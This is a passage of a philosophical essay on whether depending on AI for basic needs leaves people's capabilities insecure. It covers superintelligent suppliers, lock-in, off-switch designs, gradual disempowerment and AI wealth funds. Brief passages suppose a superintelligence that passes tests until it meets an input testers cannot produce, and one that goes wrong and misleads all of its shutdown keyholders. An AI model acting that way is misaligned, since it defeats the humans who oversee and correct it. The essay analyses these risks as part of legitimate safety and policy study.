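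This shows that a power to prevent atrocities may be worth having, but not that we should want the same agent to be able to cut off anyone's medicine. Luck's other example is closer to that of an AI that supplies people's needs. He cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should keep some unchecked power over their children, because removing it would deprive them of adequate care and intimacy, but that child-rearing should involve as little domination as possible. Luck grants that adults lack the vulnerabilities that justify this power. Parents' power also ends when their children grow up, and relatives, teachers and courts can step in before then. Gheaus's standard of as little domination as possible is still useful for a supplier, since a system that makes heart tablets needs to know chemistry and run a factory but doesn't need to be able to defeat every army.

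However, a superintelligence might have that power whatever job people gave it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that republicans usually deal with a dominating institution by reforming it, for instance by narrowing its mandate or replacing its officials. An independent central bank is acceptable partly because legislators can change its mandate and occasionally do. If the domination comes from the gap in ability, no new mandate will remove it, and a formal right to overrule the system is worthless to people who can't exercise it in practice. On this view, making the supplier less dominating would require making it less capable, not just giving it narrower duties.

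Luck concludes only that if a friendly superintelligence were bad, the loss of freedom would not be the reason. He does not claim that it would be good, and he is not confident that it would be the right kind of agent to have power over people.

### Assistance and domination in a capability model

*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) uses the capability approach to distinguish AI systems that assist people from those that dominate them. Let *Q* be all the combinations of functionings that a person could choose, given her resources, her characteristics and the society she lives in. Let *Q*\* be the combinations in *Q* that put her at or above the threshold for every basic capability. Everyone is entitled to a non-empty *Q*\*. A person's maximal life plans are the options in *Q* that no other available option beats by her own considered values.

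Suppose that an AI system changes a person's resources, characteristics or social conditions, and that she was above every threshold, or could have been, before it did so. London and Heidari hold that the change is permissible only if it meets two conditions:

- *Q*\* is still not empty afterwards;
- for each of her maximal life plans, she still has an option that is at least as good by her own values.

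Assistance requires more. Every option Beth had before the system arrived must have a counterpart afterwards that is at least as good, and at least one counterpart must be better. The options can be compared by her basic capabilities or by her own life plans. If Beth previously had to choose between her health and her house, and can now have both, the system has assisted her.

In a relationship of domination, one agent has enough power over another's information or circumstances to get her to choose what it wants, regardless of her own values. An assistant instead adopts her goals. It is unclear whether a friendly superintelligence dominates people in this sense. If an agent must use this power to dominate, the system dominates nobody, and Sparrow is wrong. If having the power is enough, the system both assists and dominates Beth, although London and Heidari describe the two as opposites.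 Republican theorists would choose the second interpretation, as *Digital Domination* (2025) does when it applies their theory to AI.

The two conditions cannot settle the question, because unused power changes nothing in Beth's resources, characteristics or society. London and Heidari acknowledge that their model covers only the time of the interaction, not a whole life. But under this model, if Beth could no longer get the tablets anywhere else, a system that stopped supplying them would empty her *Q*\* and violate the first condition, even if this only returned her to the state in which it had found her. London and Heidari also observe that relying on an AI system for something critical raises the stakes, because any fault in the system can then threaten people's freedom.

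The model also limits when a friendly system could overrule someone for their own good. London and Heidari take an example from Alan Goldman, in which a man absorbed in conversation steps onto the wrong train and his friend drags him off. The friend is justified because he knows what the man would choose, the man is ignorant of a relevant fact, there is no time to tell him, and the means are proportionate. A superintelligence might know people's values better than their friends do. But if it could speak to anyone at any moment, it would nearly always have time to tell them the relevant fact, so these conditions would rarely allow it to overrule them.

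### How the readings judge this future

On the snapshot reading, this future passes, since everyone is above every threshold whenever an assessor checks. But Nussbaum's list includes some control over one's political surroundings, and people may not have enough of it if they can vote on everything except the system that feeds them, defends them and teaches their children. It is therefore doubtful that everyone in this future could be above every threshold. The system differs from the weather, which nobody votes on either, because it could decide who gets tablets. Part of Sparrow's complaint can therefore be made without any theory of security.

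If security is defined by probability, this future counts as secure as long as withdrawal is unlikely enough. For a 90 per cent chance that the supply lasts a century, the yearly risk of losing it must be no more than about 0.1 per cent. For the same chance over a thousand years, the yearly risk must be no more than about 0.01 per cent. Beth needs only the century-long guarantee, but a society that intends to depend on the system permanently needs something like the thousand-year one.

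These figures don't show how many people would lose their supply at the same time. Suppose ten billion people each had a separate supplier with a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of failing. About ten million people would lose their supply every year, and the rest could help them. If everyone shared one supplier with the same risk, they would all lose their supply together about once in a thousand years, and no one would be left who could help. The average number of losses per year is the same in both cases.

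If security requires non-domination, people's capabilities are not secure in this future, however small the risk of losing them, because the system could withdraw everything at will and nobody could prevent it. For most suppliers, judging security by the probability of loss leads to a similar conclusion, since people who can end a supply at will sometimes do. Here the two readings lead to opposite conclusions, and those who favour the probability-based one have to explain how anyone could know the probability.

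### Evidence about the next few centuries

A good record is weak evidence of safety over such periods. Fifty years without a failure would still be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a yearly risk of nearly 6 per cent. Ruling out a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent at the same confidence level would take about 3,000 years without a failure. Running a million copies of the system would not reduce this time much, because the copies would share any flaw in its design.

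People would therefore need evidence about how the system works. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) describes what very thorough checks on an AI system might involve. Testers could put it in simulated emergencies, examine its internal computations, and see whether it tries to work out if it is being tested. These methods could miss a system that behaves well until it meets an input that testers cannot produce but it can easily recognise, such as the factors of an enormous number.

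The methods are also most reliable when the testers are at least as capable as the system they test. Finnveden and colleagues mostly have in mind AI of about human ability, which they think is enough for very stable institutions. In the future Sparrow imagines, people are much less capable than the system. They could use AI testers, with each generation checking a slightly stronger one, but they would then depend on the testers' loyalty too.

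The short lives of past empires are a poor guide to how long a superintelligence would stay in power. Human governments have fallen to invaders, lost direction when a leader died, changed with new technology, or faced rebellion. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AI could remove or weaken each of these causes of change. History provides no evidence on the separate question of how long a superintelligence would stay friendly.

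### Commitments that nobody can break

People might try to make the system's goodwill permanent instead of predicting it. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that once AI can do everything at least as well and as cheaply as a person, it will be feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

The goal would have to survive first. It could be stored in AI minds that can say how it applies to new situations, with copies in many places. Suppose each of three copies has a 1 per cent chance of a random error ε, and the errors are independent. The majority is wrong with probability

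3ε² − 2ε³,

which is about 0.03 per cent, and more copies reduce it further. The institution would then have to keep its working systems from changing their goals as they learned about the world. It could reset them often, have others supervise them, or start up a fresh copy of the original and ask for its judgement. Finally, it would have to defend itself, which might involve close surveillance of anyone able to build powerful weapons.

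Finnveden and colleagues say only that this is feasible, not that it is likely. They are least sure that people could give AI systems the intended goals and that those goals would never drift, although they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate drift from within.

If they are right, people could have more security than any state has ever offered. Congress ended AFDC with an ordinary vote, but an institution of this kind could give Beth's great-grandchildren a guarantee of their tablets that no election, coup or bankruptcy could undo.

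Such a system could preserve a mistake just as well. A majority vote among copies corrects random errors, but not an error in the original, because every copy has it. A list of basic capabilities that Europeans drew up in 1800 would probably have left out women's right to vote. *AGI and Lock-in* warns that an institution could protect incoherent values by preventing philosophical progress, and could also halt technological progress if it feared every new dilemma. A system required to supply the best heart tablets of 2100 might still supply them in 2500, even if better treatments were possible.

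Other authors share the worry. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says advanced AI could make strongly binding commitments possible and let regimes entrench themselves. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use" because it helps parties who cannot otherwise trust each other but may leave people without recourse when the stakes are high.

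A commitment also has to survive each replacement of the system. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers guarantees the United States might give about what its AI will refuse to do. A system could refuse to help build a successor unless the successor gave the same guarantee. But developers already find it hard to steer one system reliably, and steering many generations would presumably be harder. If each replacement has a 99 per cent chance of keeping the commitment, the commitment has only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred replacements. The paper points out that this method deliberately suppresses people's ability to change a system's goals, which they may need to correct accidents.

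*AGI and Lock-in* suggests a more flexible version, in which an institution could resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. The commitment might guarantee everyone adequate health care and leave the details to elections. This seems much better than fixing everything, but if voters can change what "adequate" means, they can reduce the guaranteed care to almost nothing.

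### The off switch

The same problem is starker when people ask for a way to turn the system off. If there is an off switch, whoever controls it can withdraw everyone's food, medicine and protection at once. Beth would then depend on the system's human owners or on a government. (Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, attributes domination by AI to the power of the people who develop and deploy it.) If nobody can turn the system off, everyone depends on its continued goodwill.

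A perfectly binding commitment seems to avoid both dangers, because a system that cannot withdraw the tablets has no discretion to abuse. By Sparrow's standard, a system that could not act against people's interests would leave them free. But they would still depend on the commitment having been written correctly, perhaps by people who died centuries ago and to whom nobody could appeal.

Another option is to divide control of the switch. Suppose nine people hold keys. Over some period, each has a 5 per cent chance of wanting to turn off a system that is working well, and an 80 per cent chance of recognising one that has gone wrong. If they decide independently, the number of keys required greatly affects both the chance of shutting down a working system and the chance of failing to shut down a faulty one.

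| Keys needed | Chance of turning off a good system | Chance of turning off a bad one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 37% | Almost 100% |
| 5 of 9 | 0.003% | 98% |
| 9 of 9 | Practically zero | 13% |

Requiring five keys looks excellent only if we assume that the nine keyholders decide independently. A superintelligence that had gone wrong could mislead all nine at once, especially if they got their information from it. A single panic, or a single government paying bribes, might also sway five of them. For a republican, any five who can act together also still have power over everyone else. Giving the decision to millions of voters would help with that, but it would be slow in an emergency and leave minorities dependent on the majority.

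People would also have to be able to cope without the system after switching it off. If it grows all the food and nobody else knows how to, turning it off would be a catastrophe, so people would put up with almost any lesser wrong. Even with the legal power to switch it off, they could use that power in practice only if they had a good enough fallback. That might mean keeping farms that are seldom needed, doctors who practise without the system, or a simpler set of machines that people understand. This would be expensive, and for centuries it might look like waste. But the fallback would only have to keep people above the thresholds until the system was repaired or replaced, not match everything the superintelligence provides.

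## An economy in which people no longer earn: dependence on those who control AI

People could also depend on AI for almost everything while other people control it. In this second imagined future, AI systems write the software, drive the lorries and run the farms so cheaply that hardly anyone can find paid work. Everyone lives on a monthly payment and free public services, which the government funds by taxing the companies that own the AI. Asha and Beth both get enough to stay above every threshold. Unlike the friendly superintelligence, these AI systems have no power of their own over the two women. But the government could cut the payment, or the companies could stop funding it, and neither woman could go back to earning a living.

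### Why governments and firms look after people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments and economies have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to function. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and also without trying, because somebody has to do the work. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this unintended influence may matter more than elections, and that it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

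In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Someone who buys a coffee relies on farmers, drivers and baristas who work for pay, and she can afford it because she works for pay too. Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A state that wanted a productive workforce and a motivated army had reasons to build schools and extend the vote. Even dictators need police officers who will follow orders, so they cannot treat those officers' families too badly.

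If AI replaces people in these roles, the argument continues in five steps:

1. Firms that keep employing people lose business to firms that use AI.
2. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, so people have less to spend and pay less of the tax.
3. The government gets its money from AI companies and no longer needs a healthy, educated workforce to raise it.
4. AI takes over much of the work of the police, the army and the civil service, so the government needs fewer people who are willing to carry out its orders.
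5. Looking after people, and giving them a say, now costs the government money and brings it little in return. Competition with other states and lobbying by AI companies push it to do less of both.

For these steps to happen, each firm and each government only has to respond to its own incentives. The steps don't require an AI system to seek power or anyone to plot against the public.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make much the same argument and give powerful organisations just two reasons to care about ordinary people. People bring in money, through taxes or profits, and they can affect who stays in power, by voting or by threatening revolt. A rough inequality captures this. Let *T* be the money a person brings in each year, *V* the value of her consent to those in power, and *S* the cost of supporting her. A government that cared only about itself would support her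 if

*T* + *V* > *S*.

Suppose she pays $20,000 in tax and her schooling, health care and policing cost $15,000. The government gains $5,000 even if her consent is worth nothing to it. Once AI does her job, *T* falls to zero, because taxing her monthly payment would only recover the government's own money. *S* rises because the government must now also pay for her food and rent. If *S* is now $35,000, her support depends entirely on whether her consent is worth that much to the government. *V* may also be falling, because AI surveillance makes protests easier to stop and automated soldiers do not refuse orders.

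People might keep or increase their wealth while losing influence over the economy and the state, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet even their basic needs, for example because AI companies have bid up the price of land and energy. An assessor who looked only at income and health would miss relative disempowerment, even though it could remove people's protection against absolute disempowerment.

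A monthly payment would replace people's wages but not the influence that came with earning them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government depends on its citizens' work and cooperation when it taxes them, but that citizens depend on the government when it hands out wealth from AI. Reich worried about officials' power over people on welfare, who in this future would include everybody.

### Oil states

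Some governments already get much of their money without needing most of their citizens to work. Political scientists call them rentier states because they live on rents from a resource such as oil. Drago and Laine compare these states with future governments that get their money from AI. Their essay takes its name from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies.

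But resource wealth does not determine how a government treats its people. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog between Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Each country earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed in extreme poverty while the president's circle kept the money. Eibl and Hertog attribute generous welfare in countries like Oman to rulers' fear of revolt. In terms of the inequality, ordinary people's consent was worth far more to Oman's government than to Equatorial Guinea's, despite their similar resource income.

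Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would protect people from a government with advanced AI, because such a government could detect and suppress nearly any threat. They note that a ruler who has bought off a revolt can always go back to repression.

Norway is the best counterexample. Drago and Laine report that its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per person, and that Norwegians are among the healthiest, richest and happiest people in the world. They attribute this to good government, quoting the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who says the country already had a stable democracy, working courts and little corruption when it found oil. They also cite a study in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not.

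Norway shows that a well-governed state can share out a windfall for decades, but it is weaker evidence of what happens when a state needs nobody's labour. Drago and Laine list Norway among the states that get most of their earnings from resources, yet they put oil's share of its government revenue at about 30 per cent. Much of the rest must come from workers and the firms that employ them, so the Norwegian government still has a strong interest in an educated, healthy population.

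### How strong are the incentives?

Competition may weaken the comparison between AI and oil. The owner of an oil field can collect money from it for decades, whereas an AI company has to keep spending or lose customers to rivals with better or cheaper models. If competition drives prices down, AI companies may never earn the enormous rents that Drago and Laine expect. This is a good objection to the claim that a few companies will end up with everyone's money. It is a weaker answer to the worry about governments, because cheap AI would replace workers at least as fast as expensive AI and leave people just as dependent on transfers.

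*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. But people would probably lose their jobs before they lost their votes. Millions of newly unemployed voters could elect a government that slowed the process down or wrote strong protections into law, and for some years the army would still consist of people. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that AI companies will meanwhile use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that countries that hold back will lose ground to those that do not. Which side is right may depend on how quickly AI replaces workers.

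Pensioners are another difficulty for the argument. They do little paid work, yet many democracies protect their incomes well because they vote. Today's workers also have a reason to support pensions, since they expect to grow old, but nobody would have this reason if there were no workers. However, everyone in the second future would receive the monthly payment, so the recipients would make up the whole electorate, whereas the mothers who lost AFDC in 1996 were a small and unpopular minority.

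Drago and Laine accept that an incentive doesn't guarantee a result, because cultures and institutions are slow to change. They think incentives prevail in the long run, and their chapter on the social contract cites the historian Ian Morris, who argues that societies changed their structures and values as they moved from foraging to farming to industry. But those changes took generations, and a threshold theorist also cares about people who live during the transition. The argument gives good reason to think that one of the main reasons for supporting people would disappear, but it doesn't show that the support would collapse if elections still decided who governed.

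### The Alaska dividend

Alaska has paid nearly all its residents an unearned income for more than forty years, so it offers some evidence of how secure such an income is in a democracy. In 1976 voters approved a constitutional amendment that put at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues into a Permanent Fund. The state may invest the principal but can't spend it without another amendment. The fund's investment income goes to the state's general budget "unless otherwise provided by law". Since 1982 the state has used part of this income to pay residents a yearly dividend, which was $1,000 per person in the first year.

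An ordinary statute set the formula for the dividend, as Justice Winfree explained in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). The state added up the fund's net income for the last five years, took 21 per cent of the total, and transferred half of that to a dividend account. The account therefore received slightly more than half of an average year's income, which the state divided among everyone eligible.

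In 2016 the legislature approved a transfer of about $1,362 million under the formula. The governor, Bill Walker, used his veto to cut it by 49 per cent, to $695.65 million. Each eligible Alaskan got $1,022. The full transfer would have paid each of them about $2,000, so a family of four lost roughly $4,000. Overriding the veto required the votes of three-quarters of the legislature's members, and the legislature did not hold a vote on an override.

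Alaska had a multibillion-dollar deficit, according to Courthouse News. Walker told the Associated Press (2017) that the cut was needed to ensure future dividends. This is an argument from security, since paying out less now can make a supply last longer. But no rule required Walker or his successors to pay the money later, and residents could not force them to.

Bill Wielechowski, a state senator, sued with two former legislators. They argued that the phrase "unless otherwise provided by law" allowed the legislature to set aside part of the fund's income for dividends permanently, so that the money would move each year without an appropriation that the governor could veto. But an older clause in the constitution forbids the state to dedicate revenue to a special purpose. Alaska's founders had wanted the legislature and the governor to decide each year what the state could afford.

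The court rejected the claim, holding that the 1976 amendment made an exception for money going into the fund but not for money coming out. The older clause now forbids dedications "except as provided in section 15", and the court observed that section 15 provides for only one dedication, of mineral revenues to the fund. At most, the later phrase about income might *permit* the legislature to create others. The court also found almost no discussion in 1976, among legislators or voters, of dedicating the income, and thought such a large change to the budget would have prompted some.

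The plaintiffs had some evidence. The chairs of two committees had written in 1976 that the phrase was meant to give later legislatures "maximum flexibility", including the option to pay a dividend, and in 1980 the attorney general thought automatic payments would probably be lawful. But the court's reading seems more natural, because a legislature can also be flexible by voting on a dividend every year, as Alaska's had done since 1982. Winfree concluded that the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs". The court also held that the governor could reduce the sum, even though a statute seemed to require the full amount.

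A victory would have stopped the governor from vetoing Alaskans' yearly transfer, but the legislature could still have changed the formula with another statute. Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto* quotes a critic of the ruling who said that the legislature, too, could now ignore the payments the law required. Hearings like those New York's welfare recipients won in *Goldberg v. Kelly* would not have helped either, because nobody had made a mistake about who was eligible.

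Alaska protected the savings in its Permanent Fund but not the income residents receive from it. According to a summary of a 2026 bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the fund held over $89 billion in 2025 and paid each Alaskan $1,000. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, but prices have more than tripled since then, so the 2025 payment was worth less than a third as much. The dividend rose and fell in between, but Alaska's payments would have satisfied a promise to pay "a dividend" every year despite this loss of value.

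The case provides little evidence about whether governments neglect people they don't need, because Alaska cut the dividend when it was short of money, and most Alaskans had other income to live on. It does show that a veto can halve a payment in one day, even if the payment reaches almost every voter, has a formula in law and is backed by a large fund. If people had been living on the dividend alone, the same veto could have pushed many of them below several thresholds.

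### Making the payment harder to withdraw

People have proposed several ways to secure an income from AI, or access to AI itself, but under each of them somebody could still reduce or end that income or access.

| Supply | Who could still withdraw it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Payment guaranteed by a constitution | Legislators and voters, or judges | Amend the guarantee or interpret it narrowly |
| Payment from a public wealth fund | The legislature, or the fund's managers | Repeal the law or reinvest the money |
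| Shares in each person's own name | The state, or the company's managers | Tax or seize the shares, issue many new ones, or pay no dividends |
| Allotment of computing power | The operator of the data centres, or the state | Restrict access, or order the operator to do so |

#### A constitutional guarantee

After losing in court, Wielechowski asked legislators to put the traditional dividend formula into Alaska's constitution. *Supreme Court upholds Gov. Walker's veto of half of Permanent Fund dividend* reported in 2017 that the amendment needed the legislature's approval and then a public vote. It would have prevented a repeat of Walker's veto, but the formula ties the dividend to the fund's income, so the dividend would still fall after several bad years in the markets. Under a threshold theory, the state should instead guarantee an *amount*, adjusted for inflation, and find the money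 elsewhere when the fund's income fell short.

Even a well-written guarantee depends on people willing to enforce it. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a government that no longer needed its citizens would find it easier to ignore a court. The best time to adopt a guarantee would be while the government still needs people's work and has not yet automated the police.

#### A public wealth fund

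The largest proposal of 2026 came from Senator Bernie Sanders. Roll Call (2026) reports that his bill would require AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales to pay a one-time tax of half their shares into a fund. The fund would pay dividends and support education, health care and housing. According to Fortune (2026), Sanders values it at $7 trillion and expects it to earn 5 per cent a year, enough to send every American $1,000. The president would nominate, and the Senate would confirm, seven commissioners to represent the public's interest in the companies.

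Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion. Cheques of $1,000 for about 340 million people would cost $340 billion, leaving little for anything else. No one could live on $1,000 a year. To pay everyone $20,000 at the same rate of return, the fund would need about $136 trillion, more than nineteen times as much. The estimate also assumes that AI companies would pay out 5 per cent of their value each year, but fast-growing companies often reinvest their profits and pay no dividend.

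*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, says that if the companies lost value, they would bear the losses and the government would not. The government would not have paid for the shares, but the fund would own half of each company and bear half of any fall in its value, which would hurt people who relied on the dividend.

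According to Roll Call, the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. If it did pass, a later Congress could repeal it by an ordinary vote, as Congress did with AFDC. A president could also nominate commissioners who preferred to reinvest the money. The fund might bring the United States closer to a rentier state, because the government would profit directly from AI companies and have a reason to protect their share prices. It would also do nothing for people in countries without large AI companies, whose governments would have to tax foreign firms or hope for their goodwill.

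OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a smaller version, a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. The fund would invest in a wide range of companies and could pay the returns directly to citizens. The plan, as quoted in Futurism's *OpenAI Says Not to Worry About UBI, Because It Has Another Idea*, leaves governments and AI companies to work out together how to start the fund. Tech Policy Press calls the fund's mechanisms vague. Futurism objects that people's welfare would follow the booms and busts of the technology industry, and that they need health care, food and housing that do not depend on the stock market. Spreading the investments beyond AI companies would reduce this risk but not remove it.

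OpenAI has also proposed donating between 1 and 5 per cent of its shares to such a fund, a plan it had discussed with White House officials for over a year, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. Mint's *U.S. Govt May Get 5% Stake In OpenAI* reports that the fund might follow Alaska's model. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, a 5 per cent stake would be worth about $150 per American, and a 5 per cent return on that would pay each person about $7 a year. Other companies might donate too, but donors could decide how much to give and on what terms. A fund on Alaska's model would protect its principal better than its payments, unless Congress corrected the weakness that Walker's veto exposed.

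Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, objects that AI companies are very different from the industries behind the funds in Norway and Alaska. One difference is that an oil field cannot leave the country, but an AI company could move its best models and staff to a new firm abroad, leaving the fund with half of a company worth much less.

#### Shares in people's own names

A government could instead give each person shares of their own. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* argues that ownership should be broader because, as labour loses its value, wealth will go to those who "own the robots". Tom's Hardware reports that Vice President JD Vance said President Trump supports giving Americans a stake in AI companies, but that stake could be personal property or part of a government fund.

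Personal ownership has the advantage Reich saw in property, which is that the state has to justify taking it. A governor could not halve everyone's shares by striking a line from the budget. But people could sell their shares in an emergency, or be tricked into selling them, and then have no income. A rule against selling would prevent this, but it would also stop people from moving their money out of a failing company.

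Kulveit and colleagues cite a further objection from Beren Millidge, who argues that owning capital does not preserve power during rapid technological change. The English landed aristocracy owned most of the important assets before the Industrial Revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. If Beth's shares grow by 5 per cent a year while the economy grows by 20 per cent, after twenty years she will be more than two and a half times as rich, but her share of all wealth will have fallen by 93 per cent.

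Under a threshold theory, being richer is what matters as long as prices stay the same, and the aristocrats did not starve. But Beth could fall below a threshold if AI companies bid up the price of land and energy faster than her shares grew in value. She would also have less influence over the laws that protect her property, when people with far more money might want to change them.

#### An allotment of computing power

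OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested giving everyone a share of computing power rather than money. People could use it to run AI systems, sell it or give it away. According to Tech Policy Press, OpenAI's 2026 document also expresses concern about communities without access to tokens, the units in which companies measure model use.

An allotment of computing power would help people who want to use AI to learn, start a project or contest a government decision, but it would be a poor substitute for income. Most people would have to sell some of it to buy food and other necessities, and the price of computing power has tended to fall as chips improve. If the price fell by 30 per cent a year, an allotment that first sold for $10,000 would sell for about $280 after ten years, although it might do far more work by then.

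An allotment of computing time would be easy to withdraw, because the machines would stay in somebody else's data centre. When the US government restricted Claude Fable 5, Anthropic cut off every user within hours of the order. Legal title to computing time would not have restored their access to the model. People would be more secure if they could move their allotment between several operators or run a good model on a computer at home.

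### One supplier or ten

All of these arrangements could fail, so it matters how much a person would lose at once. Suppose Asha gets each of Nussbaum's ten capabilities from a different supplier. Each supplier has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, and the chances are independent. The chance that she loses at least one capability is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

Beth gets all ten from a single supplier, which also has a 1 per cent chance of failing.

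| Loss in one year | Asha, with ten suppliers | Beth, with one supplier |
|---|---|---|
| At least one capability | 9.6% | 1% |
| At least two | 0.43% | 1% |
| At least three | 0.01% | 1% |
| All ten | Practically zero | 1% |

An all-or-nothing test measures only how likely a person is to stay above every threshold. This test seems to fit Nussbaum's theory, in which a surplus in one capability cannot make up for a shortfall in another. By this test, Beth is far more secure than Asha, who is nearly ten times as likely to fall below at least one threshold. But the test treats losing one capability and losing all ten as the same failure.

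Both women also lose the same number of capabilities on average, 0.1 a year. Beth's position is worse because losing several capabilities together usually does more harm than losing them one at a time. If Asha loses her income, she still has her health, her home and her friends while she looks for another. Beth would have to look for a new income while ill, homeless and alone. As an illustration, if harm grew with the square of the number of capabilities lost, losing all ten would be a hundred times as bad as losing one. The expected harm would then be 1 a year for Beth and about 0.11 for Asha.

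The difference grows over a lifetime. Over forty years, Asha will almost certainly lose something, but if her suppliers always recover within the year, she has only about a 16 per cent chance of ever losing two or more capabilities in the same year. Beth has a 67 per cent chance of never losing anything and a 33 per cent chance of losing everything at least once. Some people might reasonably prefer Beth's odds if her supplier always recovered within a day, but few would if a failure could last for years.

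In an economy where nobody earns, Asha's suppliers may not be independent of one another. She might rent from one company, buy food from another and see a private doctor, but pay all three from the same monthly payment. If half of each supplier's 1 per cent risk came from the chance that the payment would stop, she would have a 0.5 per cent chance each year of losing everything that depended on it. Having more shops and landlords would not reduce that risk. She would need a second income that did not come from the government or companies providing the first.
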